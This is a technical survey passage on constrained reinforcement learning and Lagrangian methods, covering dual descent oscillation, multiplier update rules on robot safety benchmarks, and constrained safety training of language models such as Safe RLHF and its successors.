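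The average over all rounds also includes the 11 fast choices at the start. Since λ never returns to zero here, it equals 0.1 times the total excess so far, so the average excess after T rounds is 10λ/T. The average cost is therefore 0.33 after 100 rounds and 0.258 after 1,000. Starting at λ = 0.8 removes this initial excess, but the choices still alternate.

### A patrol that no fixed weights produce

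The main example of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is a monitoring task with three places. From R0 the agent must go to R1 or R2. From either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. (In the usual form, each step in R1 has a cost of −1 under the first constraint, whose limit is −1/3, and likewise for R2.)

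The two requirements leave at most a third of the time for R0, so P* = 1/3. An agent achieves this by choosing between its two options with equal probability wherever it is. Slater's condition also holds, because an agent that stays put with probability 3/4 whenever it is in R1 or R2 spends 2/5 of its time in each, more than the required third.

Prices λ_1 and λ_2 now replace the requirements. Apart from a constant, a step in R0 is worth 1, a step in R1 is worth λ_1 and a step in R2 is worth λ_2. If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to R0 as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R1 and R2. If the higher price is above 1, the agent goes to the place with that price and stays there. If one price is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent neglects the place with the lower price. No best response meets both requirements in any of these cases.

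Only λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 is left. Every step is then worth the same, so every policy is a best response and the multipliers don't determine which one to use. The dual value at these multipliers is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the difficulty does not come from a duality gap.

### Feeding the price to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by keeping dual descent running after training. They treat the prices λ as part of the state, so the policy takes both the agent's situation and the current prices as input. During training, they sample many combinations of states and prices instead of applying the dual update, and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize the priced reward. Once deployed, the agent starts with λ = 0. After each epoch, which is a fixed number of steps, it raises or lowers each price according to the costs it has just incurred.

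In the two-route problem, the learned policy would be "take the fast route if λ is below 0.8". An agent that makes the trip every day and updates λ each evening follows the four-day cycle in the table. The multiplier λ records how far the agent has exceeded the constraint's limit, and a high value makes the agent take the slow route.

Their theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, the long-run average of each cost along the agent's run meets its limit. It also guarantees an expected long-run reward of at least P* − ηB²/2, where η is the step size of the price update and B bounds how much a single step's cost can differ from the limit. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded costs, an exact best response at every λ, and epochs whose average cost is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. An appendix replaces the last assumption with long epochs and a condition on the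 shape of the dual function, which makes the loss in reward slightly larger.

The proof of safety uses the fact that each multiplier in λ is at least η times the total excess so far. If the average excess stayed above zero, the multiplier would grow without bound. Slater's condition prevents this because it makes D(λ) grow with λ, so dual descent reduces multipliers that become large.

The bound on reward needs a correction when there are several constraints. The proof bounds the sum of the squared excesses over all constraints by B², but B limits each excess separately. With m constraints, the argument supports a bound of ηmB²/2 on the loss. In the monitoring task, with the paper's step size of 0.5, this raises the bound from 0.11 to 0.22, which is large next to a P* of 0.33. A smaller step size would lower the bound.

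The same proof also gives a stronger reward bound than the paper states. The paper's bound uses only that D(λ) is at least P*. But D(λ) is also at least D*, so the long-run reward comes close to D* even when the policies available at each λ have a duality gap. For example, two-route agents that may use only fixed rules have a gap of 0.2, yet they earn 0.4 by switching between rules from day to day. Teammates who must match their choices can also benefit if both see the same multipliers and break ties the same way, because the multipliers then serve as the shared signal that independent agents otherwise lack.

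In the simulated three-place task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran 1,000 epochs of 10 steps each. The probability of staying in R1 kept jumping between 0 and 1 as λ_1 crossed 1, while the share of time spent there averaged a third. They compared this with a standard primal-dual method, which improves the policy by one gradient step per price update. That method's policy also switched back and forth, but the method had to relearn the response each time. In one case the policy changed about 8,000 epochs after λ_1 passed 1, so the temporary violations were larger.

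A second experiment used a continuous 10-by-10 area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. After a million training iterations, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no reward beyond the requirements, so it tested only safety, not optimality.

The method suits tasks that go on indefinitely and let the agent measure its own costs. It does not help an agent that performs the task only once. Even on a long task, the guarantee allows periods of unsafe behaviour if lower costs later make up for them.

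### Averaging past policies

An older solution is to store the policy from every round and draw one at random before each run. In the two-route problem, a draw from one complete cycle has the optimal expected reward and cost. The method requires little more than accurate responses and enough rounds, but the agent must store every policy and may draw one whose cost is far over the limit.

If the policy class contains every randomized policy, a single policy can replace the random draw among policies. The designer has to build it by averaging the policies' occupancy measures, not their action probabilities, as in the machine maintenance example. Averaging the network parameters has no justification.

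### Smoothing the response

Entropy regularization removes the tie itself. It adds to the reward a bonus of τ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. This makes the best response unique, and it now changes gradually with λ. In the two-route problem it becomes

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 0.8)/τ)).

To get p = 0.25, the price must be 0.8 + τ ln 3, or about 0.91 for τ = 0.1. Dual descent can now converge to this price. The bonus does not lower the reward in this problem because the limit determines p. In general, it lowers the reward by at most τ ln A/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions.

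A small τ keeps this loss small but brings back the sensitivity to λ. With τ = 0.1, setting λ 0.01 too low raises the expected cost from 0.25 to 0.27. With τ = 0.01, the same error raises it to 0.48. The step size must also shrink with τ. At a step size of 0.1, dual descent settles on p = 0.25 only if τ is above about 0.009. Below that, it oscillates much as it did without the bonus.

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) add a second term, τλ²/2, which discourages high prices. Each round, their method updates the policy and the price together, by one step each. They prove that after about 1/ε⁶ rounds, the current policy is within ε of the best reward and at most ε over the limit. This last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy, not to an average over rounds. The guarantee requires Slater's condition,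 and the method keeps every action's probability above a small minimum.

The penalty on λ leaves a small violation, because λ stops changing when the excess cost equals τλ. In the two-route problem with τ = 0.01, the final cost is 0.258. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit in advance, and Ding, Wei and colleagues prove that with a suitable margin the final policy satisfies the original limit.

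### Optimistic updates

The second method from Ding, Wei and colleagues avoids the bias that regularization introduces. In ordinary simultaneous updates, each round adjusts the policy using the current price and the price using the current policy, and the two can circle the solution without reaching it. For example, if each round adds 0.1(0.8 − λ) to p and 0.1(p − 0.25) to λ, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per round until p reaches 0 or 1.

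An optimistic update first takes a trial step using the previous round's gradient. It then computes the gradient at the trial point and uses that gradient to take the real step from the original position. With this update, the distance in the example eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per round.

In general, the distance to the set of solutions provably shrinks by a constant factor per round, which is far faster than 1/ε⁶ once ε is small. This result requires stronger assumptions. All optimal policies must visit the states in the same proportions, every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state, and the step size must be small. The shrinking factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1.

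The experiment used a step size of 0.1 for every method. A standard primal-dual algorithm oscillated and ended with an unsafe policy. The regularized method ended with a safe policy but slightly less than the best reward. The optimistic method reached the best reward and met the constraint.

### From dual descent to one policy step per round

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved the convergence rates for regularized methods. It returns to dual descent, in which the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for each price before changing the price. The algorithm updates the policy by natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus, and a penalty on λ like the one above speeds up the search for the price. Once the price is good enough, a final series of policy updates produces the policy to deploy.

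The analysis relies on entropy to make the best response change gradually with the multiplier λ, so that a nearly correct λ gives a nearly correct policy. Since λ also changes only a little each round, the algorithm can start from the previous policy instead of solving each problem from scratch. With K policy steps per update of λ and an accurate first response, it needs about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) policy steps in total.

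| Method | Policy steps for error ε | Steps at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, Wei and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1, accurate first response | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 2, accurate first response | 1/ε^2.75 | 560 |
| Lu and colleagues, near-exact response to every price | 1/ε² | 100 |

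The rates omit logarithmic factors. They also assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly, so they measure computation, not the data a learner would need.

Lu and colleagues require Slater's condition and allow several constraints. They do not assume that every state is a possible starting state. They call that assumption impractical and find it in most earlier work. The regularized method of Ding, Wei and colleagues does not need it either, although Lu and colleagues list it among the methods that do. Its theorem assumes only Slater's condition, and Ding, Wei and colleagues say that it works without an exploratory start. Lu and colleagues therefore improve on that method mainly in speed.

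One of their tests is nearly the two-route problem. One action has reward 1, the other has reward 0, and the agent may take the first with probability at most 0.3. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating over 1,000 rounds, while their method settled on the optimal policy. On two small grid problems with 21 and 25 states, their method converged faster than five other last-iterate methods after a search over settings for each method. They leave large control tasks for future work.

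### Learned multipliers on robot benchmarks

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network and each update is noisy and partial. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement reports that standard algorithms with a learned multiplier did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a method Achiam had co-developed to keep every update close to safe. This overturned an earlier result.

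The learned multipliers still let costs overshoot and oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to the update rule. The multiplier adds up past excesses, which control engineers call integral control, so it keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit and then takes a long time to fall. They replaced the rule with

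λ = max(0, K_P·(current excess) + K_I·(accumulated excess) + K_D·(latest rise in cost)).

The K_P term reacts immediately, and the K_D term reacts before the cost reaches the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual update.

They tested the first two terms on four Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged one with 12 joints, and averaged four runs per setting. Adding the immediate term, with K_P set to 0.25 or 1, lowered the total violation during training for every K_I below 0.1. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot received less reward. In further runs, the K_D term prevented overshoot.

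Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after much tuning. In its Car Goal task, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 without.

The most detailed study of sensitivity to λ is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on four navigation and four running tasks, in 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. For every task they tried 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with 10 runs per value. They picked the fixed value that best matched each of two cost limits and compared it with values learned by the ordinary update and by a PID update with K_D = 0.

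| Multiplier | Settings (of 16) with mean cost over the limit | Mean cost, Goal task, limit 10 | Mean cost, HalfCheetah task, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed, chosen by sweep | 7 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 284 ± 428 |
| ordinary update | 4 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 315 ± 191 |
| PID update | 7 | 27.5 ± 2.1 | 387 ± 62 |

The ordinary update never exceeded a limit by more than about 11% on average, though single runs varied widely. No method was best in every case, and the ranking on a given task often changed with the limit. In the HalfCheetah task, the fixed multiplier's spread across runs was larger than its mean, so some runs must have ended far over the limit and others far under it, as one would expect near a tipping point like 0.8 in the two-route problem.

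Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested PID at only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001, so their results do not show that PID is worse than the ordinary update. Those values are far smaller than the ordinary update's step size of 0.035 and the K_P of 0.25 or 1 that Stooke and colleagues had used in their tests on four tasks. Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the cost gradient throughout training to match the size of the reward gradient. A fixed multiplier in their study is therefore not a fixed price per unit of cost, and some of the sensitivity may come from the rescaling.

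*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates λ with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a jump on the dual side. For a fixed policy, the best λ jumps from 0 to its cap as soon as the cost crosses the limit. An entropy bonus for the policy does not help, but a quadratic penalty on λ makes the change gradual.

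### Optimizer failures and duality gaps

Oscillation alone does not show whether there is a duality gap, because dual descent produces the same table of fast and safe choices whether or not the two-route agent may randomize. If randomization is allowed, the gap is zero and the only failure is that the algorithm never returns p = 0.25. Otherwise, the policy class excludes p = 0.25, and the best safe policy earns 0.2 no matter which optimizer is used.

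In a finite process with every randomized policy allowed, Slater's condition rules out a duality gap, so all the failures come from the optimizer. It can make an unsafe choice at a tie, alternate endlessly, start slowly from λ = 0, or overshoot because λ reacts late. Better updates or regularization can fix these problems. With a neural network, there can also be a duality gap. Ding, Wei and colleagues note that the approximation error in their theorem for limited policy classes includes any such gap. Reaching accuracy ε with their method requires that error to be of order ε⁸, while the method of Lu and colleagues requires an error of order ε⁴ for a similar class.

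The robot benchmarks do not measure the gap, but one result from Spoor and colleagues suggests that the optimizer did not always find a best response. In the Hopper task, their curve of reward against cost is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Exact best responses to fixed prices lie on the concave envelope of the reachable points, whose slope never increases as the cost rises. So unless smoothing across noisy runs distorted the curve, some of those agents were not best responses to any price. The best reward achievable within the policy class may also be a non-concave function of cost in that range, but this experiment cannot show whether it is.

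A designer could test for a gap by pooling the data from the alternating policies, weighting each step by its discount, and training one network to imitate the pooled actions. In each state, the pooled data contain the actions in the proportions given by the averaged occupancy measure. If the imitator matches the average reward and cost, the class contains the policy that dual descent failed to return. If it doesn't match them even with plenty of data and training, the class may be too limited to express that policy, in which case a better rule for updating λ will not help.

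## Safety training of a language model

A language model is a randomized policy. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the network gives every possible response a probability. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate network learns to score responses from people's comparisons of them, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict (a model that refuses every question is harmless but useless), yet a single score has to cover both.

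*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) scores harm separately and sets a limit on it. The paper describes itself as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF.

### One score for help, another for harm

"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave both harmless and harmful answers, sometimes to the same prompt. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

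The reward model R is fitted using the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators prefer response y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(R(y_1) − R(y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. The cost model C is fitted in the same way to comparisons of which response is more harmful, but its training also uses safety labels, which push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

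Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses instead. In the notation used here, the limit d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. A negative limit makes sense because safe responses have negative costs.

The multiplier follows the rule

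ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(V_c(π) − d),

with a moving average of recent costs in place of V_c(π). The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small λ slow to react. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, one update raises λ by about 8% if λ is 1, but by only 0.08% if λ is 0.01.

After three rounds, annotators judged 2.45% of responses harmful, down from 53.08%. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, annotators would prefer its responses about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These gains come from the whole procedure, which also included new annotations in every round and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers.

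Dai and colleagues tested the adjusted multiplier more directly by comparing it with fixed weights. They trained models on R − νC for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjusted multiplier. But a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier should lead to the same policy if training finds the best response. The advantage must therefore come from the training process or from a good weight that the seven values missed.

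### A penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF usually also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, typically the model before this stage of training. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) ln( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ),

averaged over prompts x. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. With a weight β > 0 on this penalty, the problem becomes

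maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

For a fixed λ, the best policy has an explicit formula. Define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β )/Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for π_ref turns the Lagrangian for one prompt, apart from the constant λd, into

β ln Z_λ(x) − β·KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the second term depends on π. It is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_λ. Each λ therefore has exactly one best policy, which reflects the strict concavity of the objective. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function,

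D(λ) = λd + β·E_x[ ln Z_λ(x) ].

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for any number of constraints. With one constraint, D is again convex with slope d − V_c(π_λ). Its second derivative is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If the cost varies between responses to some prompts, the expected cost falls smoothly as λ rises.

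The textbook duality theorem applies because the objective is concave in the response probabilities, the expected cost is linear in them, and the set of all distributions is convex. Slater's condition therefore gives a zero duality gap and an optimal λ*. If λ* is positive, the slope of D is zero there, so the expected cost of π_λ* equals the limit. λ* then determines the policy, which was not true without the penalty.

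The two-route problem shows the difference. Replace the routes with two responses to one prompt, a safe one with reward 0.2 and cost 0 and an unsafe one with reward 1 and cost 1. The limit is still 0.25, the reference model picks each response half the time, and β = 1. The unsafe response then has probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(λ − 0.8)).

| Price λ | Probability of the unsafe response | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
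| 0 | 0.69 | 0.678 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| 1.90 | 0.25 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.362 |

The dual function is smallest at λ = 0.8 + ln 3, or about 1.90, where p is exactly 0.25. The expected reward is then 0.4 and the KL penalty is 0.131, so P* is also 0.269. λ is higher than the earlier 0.8 because loosening the limit now reduces the KL penalty as well as increasing the reward. The reward rises at a rate of 0.8 per unit of cost, and the penalty falls at a rate of ln 3 as the model moves back towards the reference. With a 50/50 reference, the KL penalty differs from the earlier entropy bonus only by a constant, so the formula for p has the same form.

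Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, differs from this problem by putting half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost. The penalty's total weight relative to r − λc is therefore β(1 + λ)/2, which equals β at λ = 1 and grows with λ. In the two-response example, λ would have to be about 2.99 to reach p = 0.25, and no λ would bring p below 0.12, so a limit of 0.1 could not be met even though a strictly safe policy exists. At the paper's value of β = 0.1, however, the lowest reachable p in this example is close to zero.

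### What a strictly safe policy requires

The formula for π_λ multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so any response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π_λ. A strictly safe policy can therefore use only responses that the reference model could already write. The obvious candidate is a model that refuses harmful requests, which corresponds to a robot that stands still.

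In theory, Slater's condition holds if the reference model gives the safe response any positive probability. If that probability is only 0.001, always choosing the safe response still has a slack of 0.25, and the optimal multiplier rises only to about 8.8. But a learner that estimates D(λ) from 128 sampled responses has an 88% chance of drawing no safe response. The sampled problem then violates Slater's condition, even though the true problem satisfies it. The estimate becomes 1 − 0.75λ, which has no minimum, so λ grows without bound.

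The network must also be able to shift probability towards the safe responses. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) therefore states Slater's condition twice. Its theorem about unrestricted distributions requires that some distribution satisfy every constraint with slack, and its result about networks requires that some allowed setting of the network's parameters do so. The condition on parameters is stronger because every network policy is also a distribution. In the ledge problem with a slip probability of 0.001, for example, a strictly safe policy existed, but not in the restricted class.

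Even the stronger condition does not guarantee that a network can represent a policy with high reward. Suppose that half of all prompts are harmful, complying with any prompt gives a reward of 1, and complying with a harmful prompt also incurs a cost of 1. The limit on average cost is 0.1, and there is no KL penalty. A model that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can comply with every harmless prompt and a fifth of the harmful ones, for an average reward of 0.6. A model that cannot tell them apart can comply with at most a fifth of all prompts, so its average reward is at most 0.2. Both models have the same slack of 0.1, because both can refuse every prompt.

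### Finding the price before training

Because D(λ) depends only on the reference model's responses, a developer can minimize it without training anything. Huang and colleagues propose sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them for reward and safety, and finding λ* by convex optimization. They then train the language model once, with λ* fixed. They illustrated this with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The developer can reuse the scored responses for other limits and values of β.

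One formulation requires the model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least b. In the convention used here, the cost limit is d = V_c(π_ref) − b. Adding a constant to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves this constraint unchanged, which is useful because Bradley–Terry comparisons cannot determine such constants.

The estimate of D(λ) is the weak point. At β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, so one or two of the 128 responses to a prompt can dominate the estimate. The formula also assumes that training produces π_λ*, which a network may only approximate.

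Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore return to dual descent in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, but start from the one-shot value of λ. After each pass through the training data, they sample 64 responses from the current model for each of 600 prompts, measure the average safety score and adjust λ. They use the same total number of passes as in one-shot training.

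In tests with required safety improvements of 3 to 9 points, the one-shot method tended to fall short of the small targets and overshoot the large ones, while the iterative method stayed closer to all of them. Its responses were also more helpful at the same level of safety, and with a target of 5, fewer of them had safety scores below −20. The same reward and cost models provided both the training signal and these scores, so the results measure how well each method optimizes the scores and are only indirect evidence of how safe the responses are.

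A second experiment constrained both harmlessness and humour. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when both had to improve by 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both had to improve by 1.

In their theory, the parametrization gap ν measures what the network cannot represent. It is much like the ε of the gridworld but also covers errors in the KL penalty. The duality gap is at most proportional to ν if the network can represent a policy whose slack exceeds a multiple of ν. For the trained policy itself, the bounds on lost reward and on deviation from the optimal safety score shrink only as √ν, so making ν 100 times smaller makes these bounds only 10 times smaller.

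The theory does not explain why the iterative method did better. The iterative method's bound on the safety error has an extra factor of at least 2, which grows when the dual function is nearly flat around its minimum. But an upper bound can be loose, and neither method's bound includes the error from estimating λ* with a limited sample.

### Guarantees for the model that developers keep

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents a method that needs less memory. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for the optimal policy for the reward. If π is optimal for the reward r, then r equals β ln(π/π_ref) up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

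Du and colleagues first train one model on helpfulness comparisons, so that its log-ratios stand in for the reward. They then train a second model on harm comparisons, using

c = (r − β ln(π/π_ref))/λ + a constant for each prompt.

This takes two trained models, whereas Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the language model.

The theorem assumes a strictly safe policy and a known number ρ at least as large as the usual bound on the multiplier, with the KL penalty included in the rewards. After K rounds, the method returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. That policy's lost reward and excess cost shrink as 1/√K, apart from errors due to limited data. Those errors include a factor that grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs, which is extremely large for text.

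The tested versions also differ from the one in the theorem. One fixes λ by hand at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2, adjusts λ for 20 training steps with a public cost model, and keeps the resulting model. Du and colleagues report that their methods did best on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but that the final Safe RLHF model did better on its own dataset, by both automatic scores and GPT-4's judgments.

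They also report that adjusting λ greatly improved the model, but another table contradicts this. At the limit they chose, 1.495, the model with adjusted λ scores −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness, while the model with λ fixed at 3 scores 10.6 and 0.1 on the same dataset with the same scoring models.

Li and colleagues seek a guarantee for the final policy, because a developer deploys one model rather than an average over rounds. Their method uses optimistic updates to suppress the oscillation of λ. They prove that, when the policy can be any distribution over responses, the policy and λ converge to the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, p_min can be at most about 10^(−450).

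For networks, the paper proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on p_min and on the error of each update. It states that the neighbourhood shrinks as this error approaches zero. But the error is measured against an exact update of the same network, so it can be zero even if the network cannot express the optimal distribution. The error therefore does not account for a duality gap, which can exist even when Slater's condition holds over the parameters.

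The language model experiment used deliberately large step sizes, about five times Safe RLHF's rate for the policy and at least 12 times its rate for λ. At these settings, the optimistic update of λ gave higher scores for both helpfulness and safety than the ordinary update. This shows that the optimistic update tolerates large steps, but not how much it helps at normal ones.

| Method | Where a strictly safe policy must exist | What the theory covers | Measured result |
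|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | not stated | no guarantee for the trained model | harmful responses fell from 53% to 2% |
| Huang and colleagues | among all distributions | exact λ* and the matching distribution | missed small and large safety targets in later tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | in the network, with a margin for ν | policy errors of order √ν | closer to safety targets than one-shot training |
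| Du and colleagues | among all distributions, with ρ known | a policy drawn from a random round | best on TruthfulQA, behind Safe RLHF on its dataset |
| Li and colleagues | among all distributions, or in the network | the final policy | better than ordinary updates at large step sizes |

All these experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues list tests on larger models as future work. Safe RLHF also covered only single exchanges. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a continuing conversation as a discounted CMDP, gives an algorithm that uses no fitted reward models, and proves that it converges to the global optimum.

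### The case for a fixed penalty

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue against adjusting a multiplier. They object that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average over training rounds, and that a developer cannot average the parameters of a large network. They instead maximize the reward minus a fixed λ times any expected cost above the limit. Coauthor Arnob Ghosh had proposed this one-sided penalty for robust problems.

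They claim that if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best safe policy. The proof tacitly assumes that rewards are not negative. Suppose that the safe response has reward −1 and cost 0, the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 0.6, and the limit is 0. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.5, the bound allows λ = 2. The unsafe response is then worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the safe one −1, so the best policy always gives the unsafe response and exceeds the limit by 0.6, which is more than ε. The theorem holds for negative rewards too if λ is at least 2R_max/ε.

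The repaired theorem requires only that some policy meets the limit, not strong duality or Slater's condition, so it still applies to a network with a duality gap. If strong duality holds, the penalty gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem does. Every policy then satisfies V_r(π) ≤ P* + λ*(V_c(π) − d), so any fixed λ above λ* makes the best penalized policy exactly safe and optimal. In the two-response example with β = 1, every λ above 1.90 gives p = 0.25.

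In practice, λ matters more than this suggests. When Pandit and colleagues tuned λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) stayed unsafe. At λ = 30, all responses were safe according to their cost model, but helpfulness dropped. An exact optimizer would lose no helpfulness from a larger λ. A likely cause of the drop is that the safety gradient is zero below the limit and 30 times the cost gradient above it, so noisy estimates near the limit can push the model much further than necessary.

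Their objection to Lagrangian methods is partly right. Without a KL penalty, dual descent may produce policies that perform well on average over rounds even though no single policy is good, and the guarantee of Du and colleagues applies to a randomly drawn policy. But Lagrangian methods don't always need this averaging. With a KL penalty, and when the policy can be any distribution, π_λ* alone meets the limit, and Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues bound the error of a single policy, though it may still exceed the limit slightly.

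Pandit and colleagues also say that a developer would have to tune the multiplier for each prompt, but this is necessary only if each prompt has its own limit. A limit on the average over all prompts needs only one multiplier.

The fixed penalty also applies only to expected cost, which is an average over responses, and Pandit and colleagues state that it does not enforce safety for each response. Their separate method for this generates several candidate responses and picks the one with the highest reward after a penalty for that response's excess cost. In a test with 80 prompts and 10 candidates for each, a human reviewer judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. The method helps only if at least one candidate is safe and the cost model scores it as safe.

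They also trained a new cost model, and one experiment separates its effect from that of the penalty. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| new | adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| new | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

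The penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points, the new cost model alone raised it by 11, and the two together raised it by 30. The gain may be smaller on other prompts, because the test prompts came from the study's own collection, which also supplied the training data for the new cost model.

### Rare harms and wrong scores

A limit on expected cost allows rare severe harm if other responses are safe enough. Under the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used, 95% of a model's responses could have a cost of −4 and the other 5% a cost of 16, since the average would be −3. Because costs can be negative, very safe answers to ordinary questions can offset dangerous answers to others. Giving each harmful response a cost of 1 and every other a cost of 0 would prevent this and make the limit a cap on the share of harmful responses, but it would treat mild and severe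 harm alike.

The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. Dai and colleagues report that their combined cost model classified 85.8% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 57.8% for the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from the same project's test data. The model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The two evaluations may have used different versions of the model or different thresholds.

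Such errors can undermine Slater's condition. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" was scored as unsafe, apparently because of its wording. If the cost model penalizes refusals, a policy of refusing harmful requests may no longer count as strictly safe, and λ may rise even though the model behaves well.

Pandit and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry comparisons. They argue that because k responses have k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a safe response a positive cost. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the cost of a slightly less safe one rises to 0.1 once there are about five responses. But the Safe RLHF loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number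 of comparisons. With that loss, the less safe response in their example has a cost of −0.45 for any number of comparisons. The errors on real data must therefore have another cause, such as sensitivity to keywords.

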